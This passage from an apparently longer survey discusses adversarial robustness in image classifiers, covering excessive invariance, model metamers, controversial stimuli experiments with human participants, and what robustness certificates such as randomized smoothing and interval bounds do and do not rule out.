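To show how far the failure can go, the researchers built an ImageNet network that turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture contains, and recovers the picture exactly when run in reverse. Only 1,000 of those numbers, one per class, determine the network's answer. The researchers took these 1,000 numbers from one picture and all the others from a second picture, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same score as the first picture for every class. The network's error rate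 was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard design. A search on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced similar pictures, with scores that matched approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence. Once a network has learned a few highly predictive features, the loss does little to make it learn the rest, which is also how shortcuts arise.

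However, none of these networks had adversarial training, and the changes to the pictures had no size limit. Adversarial training might well reduce the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, pictures altered to match a second picture's representation in a robust network usually came to look like the second picture.

### Digits that change within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that robust training can make excessive invariance worse. They consider the smallest change that would make people give a picture x a different label:

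ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : people give x + δ a different label }

A model that keeps its answer under every change up to a budget larger than ε*(x) must get at least one altered picture wrong. A budget below ε*(x) avoids this, but the model may still change its answer under larger changes that people would ignore.

No budget avoids both errors, because pixel distance doesn't match how different two pictures look to people. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch is an ℓ2 change of 19, but people can't see random noise of the same size. A model that ignores every change of that size will call the pineapple a goldfinch. They prove that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a measure could label each new picture by its nearest labelled neighbour.

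They tested the argument on MNIST digits, the only dataset on which researchers had made models robust to large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and made the original look more like it, up to a limit on the size of the change. One author also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label.

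The program succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand edits on 88% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% and the hand edits on 26%. A separate attack, which typically changed 25 of the 784 pixels, succeeded on 55%. The table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people on the new label for the program's successful alterations. All three agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

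| Classifier | A few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The samples are small. The middle column covers about 21 digits, so the undefended classifier's 33% is only seven of them, and that classifier isn't a good model of human vision either. The 0% is also close to what successful ℓ∞ training would produce, because a classifier that never changes its answer within 0.3 must disagree with people whenever a perturbation of that size changes the label they choose.

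More worryingly, robust training can reduce agreement with people on changes larger than the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose. A network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended one did on alterations of 0.3 and above. Robustness barely extends past the training budget, since a network trained at 0.3 resists few attacks at 0.4. The unwanted insensitivity therefore covered larger changes than the protection did.

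A certified classifier failed in the same way. It was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test digits, judged by their original labels, under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. The proof was correct, but some of the changes it covered turn one digit into another. People had switched labels on 37 of the 100 digits, so a classifier that never changed its answer would have agreed with them about as often. On the hand-edited digits, the certified classifier agreed with people 12% of the time.

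Such a classifier can still do well on the ordinary test set, because few MNIST digits lie between classes. MNIST also contains features that are harder to change than a digit's shape. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and remains predictive after changes of 0.4. Few people would accept it as a reason to read a digit as an 8.

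They also describe a simple task in which this happens. The true label is the sign of a feature that equals +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature equals +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label outside the dataset, but collecting and cleaning the data has made the two match in, say, 99% of examples. A classifier that uses only the second feature is then about 99% accurate under any ℓ∞ attack of up to 0.99. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5 can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's output. The shortcut therefore explains both the high robust accuracy and the excessive invariance.

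Adding shifted and rotated digits to adversarial training brought the networks closer to people, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

How much this matters for photographs is unclear, because the usual perturbation budgets are much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255, four times the standard ImageNet budget, made a cat look like a shower curtain. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks at the standard CIFAR-10 budget sometimes changed what people saw, but they showed people only the attacked pictures that their network got wrong. Excessive invariance would appear among the other 7,371 pictures, which the network still labeled correctly but people might not have.

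### Pictures that a network treats as equivalent

A perturbation within a budget stays close to an existing picture. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched much further away for model metamers. These are inputs that produce almost the same activity in a network as a natural photograph or sound does, whatever they look or sound like to a person. The term comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people.

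To make one, the researchers chose a photograph and a stage of the network, and recorded the activity A at that stage. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the activity that the adjusted noise produces. Each stage of these networks receives only what earlier stages pass on, so once one stage matches, all later ones match too, including the answer. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs match each other, and if the network gave both the same label.

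If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer of a bird photograph as a bird. Online participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 categories, such as bird, chair and oven. For ten standard networks, participants recognised fewer metamers when the matched stage was later, and their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%) at the last stages. Many of these metamers looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as easily as the original photographs.

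Adversarial training made metamers substantially more recognisable to people, and the improvement over standard networks was significant for all five adversarially trained networks in the main comparison. Training on random changes of the same size did not give the same benefit. Neither did training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, so a shift from texture to shape is not enough to explain the improvement. Networks that recognise spoken words showed a similar pattern, and people generally understood metamers from the robust ones better.

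For every network that Feather and colleagues tested, people recognised late-stage metamers less often than natural pictures. The researchers note that choosing among 16 categories makes performance look better than it is, since people can beat chance even on badly distorted pictures. Earlier work had shown, mainly with sample pictures, that robust networks have more human-like representations. The experiment confirms this with human participants, but it also shows that these networks still treat some inputs as equivalent when people don't.

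More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that the degree of robustness doesn't explain it. An auditor who sees only a robustness score would miss these differences in recognisability.

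The remaining mismatch seems to come largely from quirks of individual networks. Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from a standard network, and they tended to do best on the metamers that people recognised best. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching a picture to several networks at once can give natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late stages. Adversarial training may therefore work partly by removing these quirks, as Crawford and colleagues' experiments also suggested.

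In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for pictures that differed as much as possible from a reference picture while the network still gave them a similar score for the reference's class. They measured the difference in the pixels, in a middle layer or in a deep layer. Twenty-five people then sorted these pictures into 12 categories. They recognised pictures generated for an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 more often than those generated for a standard one, but the advantage shrank when the difference was measured in deeper layers. Deep-layer changes tended to alter things like viewpoint or the number of objects, so the robust network was most like people in its tolerance of simple changes, such as brightness and contrast.

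### Making classifiers disagree

A network can also be wrong about pictures that resemble no particular photograph. To find such errors, someone normally has to know the right answer. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid this by searching for an image on which two models confidently disagree. If model A is sure that it shows a 7 and model B is sure that it shows a 3, at least one must be wrong, and people's answers will count against at least one of them. In its simplest form, the search maximises

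min { p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }

where each p is the probability that a model gives to its assigned label for image x. The minimum is high only if both models are confident.

Adversarial training usually helped in these contests. When the researchers paired a digit classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks with standard networks, the resulting images often contained traces of a digit, and people tended to see the digit that matched the robust classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained networks predicted people's judgements better than every other model except a hybrid trained to model what images look like as well as to label them. No model predicted a person's judgements as well as other people's judgements did.

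These contests mostly compare robust networks with weaker models. When Golan and colleagues paired robust networks with each other, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images. Reznik and colleagues argue that such images are a poor test of a classifier's boundaries between classes, because it was never trained to reject images that contain no object.

### Four robust classifiers and 60 people

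Reznik and colleagues therefore searched for disagreements among images that contain object-like forms. They used BigGAN, a program that generates pictures from a list of random numbers and a choice of classes. For each image, they picked two robust ImageNet classifiers, f and g, and gave them different target classes, A and B. An evolutionary search then adjusted 128 of BigGAN's input numbers and the mixture of the two classes to maximise

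log f(A | x) + log g(B | x)

which is highest when each classifier is certain of its own target. The search worked by trying many candidates and keeping what scored well, so it needed only the classifiers' outputs.

All four classifiers were adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The researchers used four animal classes (such as lions and golden retrievers) and four vehicle classes (such as container ships). There were six pairs of classifiers and 56 ways to assign two different target classes to each pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

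Sixty participants judged 168 images each, and each image was seen by ten people. Participants chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. In the table, each classifier's agreement score covers only the half of the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. Robust accuracy comes from a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people on images that target it |
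|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

None of these scores differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance. The majority view of the other nine people predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply too confusing to classify. The classifiers did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way, scoring 45.3% to 54.5%. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority view of the other people matched them about 93% of the time.

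A second measure gave more weight to choices that people or classifiers made confidently. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, scored slightly above zero, at 0.10 and 0.15. The other two classifiers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

The classifiers agreed with people more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on images designed to make two of the other classifiers disagree. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time.

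### How much does chance-level agreement show?

The chance-level result follows partly from the experiment's design. The two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers, and participants must choose one of the two, so every response agrees with exactly one classifier. The four scores must therefore average about 50%, however human-like the classifiers are.

The individual scores could still have been very different. To check whether the experiment could detect such a difference, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who followed the preferences of each of the four classifiers in turn, with enough randomness added to match how often real people disagreed. The classifier that the simulated participants followed scored 85.5% to 87.9%, even though every image in its test was designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The other three would then have to average about 38%.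 The experiment would therefore have revealed it if one of the classifiers had captured how people categorise these images.

All four classifiers would also score near 50% if they were about equally close to people but made different mistakes, because the search would find each one's mistakes about equally often. The simulation doesn't cover that case. The result shows that none of the four stands out as closer to people, and that for any of them, a search can easily find an image that people find clear but the classifier confidently gets wrong. It doesn't show that they agree with people only half the time on generated images in general, let alone on photographs.

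The 17 other classifiers provide better evidence about the general gap, because nobody chose the images to fool them and their scores did not have to average 50%. Their agreement with people was 17.3 points above the 50% expected by chance with two options, compared with 31.3 points for pairs of people. This may still understate how well they agree with people in general, because each image had confidently misled at least one strong robust classifier, and the 17 had similar training and may share some of its weaknesses. However, they did not all share one non-human way of classifying the images, since pairs of them agreed only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

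More robust classifiers did not agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues correlated both measures of agreement with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy and model size. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 classifiers, a correlation would have to be almost 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. But Feather and colleagues also found no significant relationship among adversarially trained networks, using a different test and different images. Both results count against using a higher robustness score as evidence of more human-like categories once a model has had adversarial training.

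Neither result shows that adversarial training is useless for making models agree with people. Reznik and colleagues tested no standard networks on their images, so their experiment can't show whether robust training increased or reduced the classifiers' agreement with people. The metamer experiments and the earlier contests suggest that it usually increases it. This fits the finding that researchers can use robust networks to steer what people see.

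All 21 classifiers were trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and other kinds of robustness might give different results. Golan and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks predicted people's judgements better than one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Tausani and colleagues found the reverse pattern with ResNet-50s. When the search changed deep layers, pictures from the ℓ∞-robust model stayed recognisable, unlike those from the ℓ2-robust one, although only other networks judged the ℓ∞ pictures. The choice of norm matters, but these studies don't establish which norm brings models closer to people.

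Adversarial training controls a model's answers only near the training photographs, and the generated images did not have to be near any photograph, so the classifiers did not fail at what they were trained to do. Two equally robust models can therefore classify images far from the photographs differently. Salvatore and colleagues found that even robust networks confidently assign a class to a far more varied set of inputs than its natural photographs, which suggests there is a lot of room for such differences. Reznik and colleagues propose training classifiers to model what each class looks like, as the hybrid in the earlier contests partly did, but no one has tested whether this would bring their category boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.

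### Labels and reasons

All these experiments compare labels, which are only indirect evidence about reasons. Golan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, which works because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. It would agree with people on nearly every ordinary picture, for a reason no one would endorse. Even a score of 86% on the controversial images would not have shown that a classifier recognised a container ship by its hull rather than the water around it.

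Disagreement is more informative, but it doesn't identify a shortcut either. When ten people label an image a lion and a classifier confidently labels it a golden retriever, the people and the classifier must be using different features or weighing the same ones differently. Many of the images blend two classes, so a person might go by the face and the classifier by the colour and texture of the fur. People would accept both as reasons for telling a lion from a retriever, and the disagreement would be about how much each should count. To find out whether the classifier had used the fur or the grass behind the animal, researchers would have to change one and leave the other alone.

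## What does a robustness certificate rule out?

Researchers who swap the grass behind a cow for sand learn how a classifier responds to that one change. A certificate covers infinitely many changes at once, provided they are small. For a classifier g, an input x and a radius R, it proves that

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < R

A robustness certificate involves neither the true label nor any particular feature, and even a classifier that always answers "panda" satisfies it. To infer a model's reasons from a certificate, an auditor also has to know how large a change to the input would add or remove a given feature.

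### Proofs and failed attacks

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a failed attack shows only that this attack found no damaging change. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by measuring the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a certificate covers the required radius. *PatchCURE* (2023) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) point out that no attack within the perturbation set can push accuracy below this share.

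Certified accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under attack. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255, one with ordinary adversarial training and the other with training meant to make proofs easier. Certified accuracy was measured on the first 500 test images.

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
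|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Trained for certification | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |

For the first network, attacks and proofs together leave about 72% of the pictures undecided, even though the proof program had up to ten minutes for each. An auditor who demanded certificates would reject this network because it is hard to analyse, although nobody has shown that it is fragile on the undecided pictures. The two networks may use similar features, because De Palma trained the second to imitate the first one's internal representation. A large difference in certified accuracy therefore needn't reflect any difference in the reasons the networks rely on.

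### Bounding the output layer by layer

One way to get a certificate is to follow the whole perturbation set through the network. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. It computes the same range for every neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues to the class scores. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, the program issues a certificate.

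These bounds can be too cautious. Suppose a picture has two pixel values, both 0.5, and the budget is 0.1, so each value can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the correct class leads by

lead = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

The lead is 0.3 on the unaltered picture and never drops below 0.1 within the budget, but the program can't issue a certificate. h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.2, so the program calculates a worst case of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1. However, h₁ falls to 0.8 only when both values are 0.4, and h₂ is then 0, so the lead is 0.1.

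Branch-and-bound, a slower method, fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ > x₂, the lead is 2x₂ − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1. The lead is positive in both cases, so the picture is certified. A real network can require a vast number of splits, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the network's size. Developers therefore often include the interval bounds in the training loss, which produces networks that are easier to certify but less accurate.

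*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead limits how fast the output can change. If an input change of size d can move a two-class network's score f(x) by at most K × d, the answer can't flip within a radius of |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives an upper limit for K. Ten layers that could each double a change would give K = 1,024 and a radius too small to be useful, so *LipNeXt* uses only layers that can't enlarge a change.

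In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) place a simple certifiable classifier on top of an existing network's representation. The classifier picks the class whose typical examples are closest to the input in that representation. The certificate takes the representation as given, so if the network represents cows mainly by their meadows, the certified answer depends on meadows.

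### Randomized smoothing

Layer-by-layer bounds become loose on large networks. The method that Cohen and colleagues analyse, randomized smoothing, needs no knowledge of the network's insides. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify a picture, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks f for an answer, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g's answer is constant within an ℓ2 radius of

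R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The radius is σ/2 times the difference between these values. With σ = 0.5, that is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the picture by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Many different classifiers would give 99% of the original cloud to class A, and the one that loses the most votes after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that classifier, class A keeps a share of

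Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

For a change of size 1, this is Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, so class A still wins. The share falls to 50% at a change of size 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same shares would switch its answer.

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the certificate is statistical. In the main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a value that p_A very probably exceeds. They allowed at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure would certify a radius within which g was not robust. If all the copies in the second step agree, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9 with 100,000 copies and 0.75 with 100.

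The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f may remain fragile. A company that certified g but deployed f to save computing time would have no guarantee for its product. If the company deployed g, it would still have to estimate the vote from a limited number of noisy copies of each picture and abstain when the result was close. An ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

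Smoothing also affects which features a classifier can use. Heavy noise hides fine detail but barely alters the average of a large region. Suppose a classifier uses only the average brightness of the ground, which fills half of a 224 by 224 colour picture, and that this average is 0.1 away from the point where the answer changes. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves an average over 75,264 values by only 0.002, so almost every noisy copy gets the same answer and the procedure certifies its maximum radius of 1.9. A classifier that identified the animal correctly in 99% of noisy copies would get a smaller radius than this one.

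### How much can researchers certify?

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably since 2019, mostly because developers now remove noise from the noisy copies of each image before classifying them. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) do this with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. They found that the diffusion model's mistakes can produce pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on, so they trained the classifier on especially bad examples of such pictures.

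| Work | Data | Radius | Unaltered pictures | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | 68% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| De Palma | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% |
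| De Palma | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 55.2% | 35.1% |

The 2025 smoothing results come from only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure could easily be off by several points. They are still much higher than the best results without random sampling. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the certified figure is less than half the 73.7% that the leading network on RobustBench scores under attack, although that network is much larger and was trained on far more data.

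With a denoiser, the certified model includes the image generator as well as the classifier, and the generator has learned its own regularities. It could restore a blurred patch around a cow as grass because cows usually stand on grass. The certificate for the combined model would still be valid.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 61.9% on NIH chest X-rays at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A certificate at that radius might rule out reliance on some of the subtler hospital cues, but not on inverted colours.

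### A watermark outside the radius

A radius of 1.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, limits the changes to all the pixel values together. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, it allows a change of about 0.003 per value, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale.

Now take a small watermark, 20 pixels by 20, and suppose that removing it changes all three colour values of each pixel by half the possible range. The size of that change is

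√(20 × 20 × 3 × 0.5²) = √300 ≈ 17.3

This is about fifteen times the certified radius. The certificate would cover removing a mark of the same size only if the mark differed from the picture beneath it by at most about eight brightness levels.

More noise wouldn't solve the problem. With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, so a radius of 17.3 would require σ of about 4.5, or four and a half times the range from black to white. Noise that large would destroy almost all of the picture.

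Certificates designed for patches can cover the watermark. *CertMask* (2025) certifies ImageNet answers against any change inside one square patch that fills 1%, 2% or 3% of the picture. It masks parts of the picture and checks whether the classifier still gives the same answer. The watermark in the example fills only 0.8%, so such a certificate would prove that the mark alone doesn't determine the answer, however bright it is. But it wouldn't cover a line of text wider than the patch, printed across the middle of the picture.

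### Features a certificate excludes and features it allows

If someone can add or remove a feature with a change to the picture smaller than the radius R, the certificate proves that doing so wouldn't change the classifier's answer. So no such feature decides the answer for that picture by itself.

The certificate also covers combinations of changes. Suppose two faint marks lie on separate pixels and removing either takes an ℓ2 change of 0.8. Removing both takes √(0.8² + 0.8²), or 1.13, which is within a certified radius of 1.16. Removing three such marks takes 1.39, which the certificate doesn't cover. The certificate holds even if nobody knows the marks exist, which is an advantage over tests that swap backgrounds or paste in watermarks.

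A model may still rely on any feature that can only be removed by a change larger than the certificate covers. These features include backgrounds, bird feeders and most visible marks, as well as the shape of the animal itself, and the certificate doesn't distinguish between them.

Features too small to change a certified answer can still contribute to it. Suppose "horse" leads by five points, two of which come from a faint mark. Without the mark, "horse" still leads by three, so the answer stays the same and the certificate is valid. On a blurrier picture where "horse" leads by only one point, removing the mark would change the answer, so the picture couldn't get a certificate large enough to cover that removal. An auditor looking for faint shortcuts should therefore pay most attention to the pictures that fail certification.

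A certificate also applies to only one input. If 64% of test pictures are certified, each of the other 36% is either misclassified or lacks a large enough certificate, and none of the certificates applies to pictures from a new hospital. A developer can compute a certificate for each new picture, because the procedure doesn't need the true label, but this took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet picture.

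For the same reason, a certificate can't confirm that an answer is right. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) warn against treating a certificate as a sign that a label is correct, since a wrong label can have a valid certificate. For instance, the hospital-tag classifier's wrong answers at the reversed hospital are just as certifiable as its correct answers elsewhere. The radius can also include changes to the input that should change the answer, as it did for the certified digit classifier that disagreed with people.

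### Rotations and lighting

Raising every pixel value in an ImageNet picture by 0.4 is an ℓ2 change of about 155, yet people still recognise what the picture shows. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies answers against such changes by smoothing over the amount of brightening, which is the only number the attacker controls, instead of over all the pixels.

This works directly for brightness because brightening a picture twice is the same as brightening it once by the total. Rotation is harder because each turn blends neighbouring pixels, so two small turns don't give quite the same picture as one large turn. The method therefore samples many angles, bounds how much the picture can change between neighbouring angles, and checks that an ordinary ℓ2 certificate at each sampled angle covers that change.

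The table shows results for 500 ImageNet pictures. The last column gives the accuracy of an undefended network under the strongest attack tried. That network scores 74.4% on unaltered pictures.

| Change to the whole picture | Certified accuracy | Undefended network, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
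| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

For rotation and scaling, the undefended network's accuracy under attack is higher than the certified accuracy, although a stronger attack might reverse that. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation, but certified accuracy is lower for these than for simpler changes.

Some safety engineers want certificates that don't depend on random sampling. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, aim to verify networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands. Their tool, Super-DeepG, bounds each pixel's value between two straight lines as the angle changes. It fits the lines to sampled angles, moves them apart far enough to cover the angles in between, and passes the resulting bounds through the network layer by layer.

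*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) similarly certifies robustness to camera movements. A homography is the distortion of a flat surface seen from a new position, so the method treats the scene as flat, which is more accurate for a traffic sign than for a cow. When the camera rolled by up to 5°, 69% of CIFAR-10 cases were certifiably robust, but only 10% were when it pitched up or down by the same amount. For networks that read traffic signs, no cases were certifiably robust under any of the six movements tested.

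Certificates like these can rule out a particular shortcut. In Fawzi and colleagues' example, where pictures with vertical lines are slightly brighter, a certificate covering that difference in brightness would prove that brightness alone doesn't decide the answer. But all these changes affect the object and its surroundings together. Rotating a picture of a cow in a meadow by 30° leaves the cow in the meadow, so a classifier that relies on grass can still pass.

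### Changes learned from data

Most natural variation has no simple formula. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) estimate the variation from examples. For each input, they find the 500 most similar training examples, measure how much these differ in each direction, and add more noise in the directions where they differ more. The certified region is then an ellipsoid stretched in those directions instead of a ball.

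On a task that asks whether a face is smiling, the new method had a certified accuracy of 92% with σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. Ordinary smoothing also scored 45% with twice as much noise, which suggests that it was giving every face the same answer. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage because the same σ produces different amounts of noise in the two methods and the certified regions don't match. The tests also used only 100 faces.

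The guarantee also applies only if the noise keeps the same shape when the picture changes. Normally, a user who submitted the changed picture would get noise fitted to that picture's own neighbours. The guarantee is also limited to the directions in which the similar examples vary. If every similar picture of a cow includes grass, no direction in the ellipsoid leads from grass to sand, so the method does not test the correlation between cows and grass, which an auditor would most want to break.

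An image generator lets a certificate cover a wider range of changes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) defines a meaningful change as movement in one direction through the space of numbers that a generator turns into pictures. This requires each direction to change only one property, and to do so smoothly. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) states that anyone who verifies a detector this way also has to trust the generator. The certificate won't cover a cow on a beach, for example, if the generator never draws one.

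*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also certifies robustness to changes in named concepts. It studies classifiers that first identify which concepts a picture contains and then use that list to choose a label. If "grass" is on the list and the certificate covers an error in any one concept, changing "grass" alone can't change the label. This comes closer to a certificate about reasons than a pixel radius does, but it depends on the "grass" detector responding to grass and on the other detectors not using grass as a clue.

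### Backgrounds and shifts in the data

None of these methods proves that the classifier's answer would stay the same no matter what replaced the background. The background can fill most of the picture, and the possible replacements don't lie along a few known directions. A developer could get this guarantee by cutting out the object and giving the classifier nothing else, but would then have to trust the program that finds the object's outline.

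In the nearest substitute, people first mark which parts of the input are spurious. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares training methods that use these marks, including one called Cert-R⁴. The table shows average sensitivity to changes in the spurious and core features. Lower numbers mean the changes have less effect.

| Dataset | Spurious, ordinary training | Spurious, Cert-R⁴ | Core, ordinary training | Core, Cert-R⁴ |
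|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 497 | 0.93 | 332 | 39.4 |
| DecoyDERM | 6,742 | 1.30 | 7,919 | 454 |
| ISIC | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Plant | 4,011 | 89.4 | 4,411 | 97.8 |

On the two "decoy" datasets, the model became far less sensitive to the spurious features than to the core ones, as an auditor would want. On Plant, both sensitivities fell by about the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changed. On ISIC, both rose. Low sensitivity to spurious features is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on the core ones, since a model can also achieve it by becoming less sensitive to all features.

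Other certificates apply to a whole dataset. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) guarantees a level of accuracy under any shift within a given Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that examples have to move to turn one dataset into the other. Some examples can therefore move a long way if others don't move. The method can also measure distance by something other than pixels, so it covers visible colour shifts that would be very large in ℓ2. It could therefore limit the accuracy lost to a shortcut such as the red and green tints that Moayeri and colleagues planted.

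To use the guarantee, a hospital would need to know that its own data lie within the certified distance. Even then, the guarantee covers only the model's accuracy, not how the model achieves it. In the X-ray example, a tag must change by at least 1 to cross zero. A shift with an average distance of 0.1 can therefore reverse at most about a tenth of the tags, so the classifier that reads only the tag would still be at least 85% accurate.

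## Could a better perturbation set make robustness sufficient?

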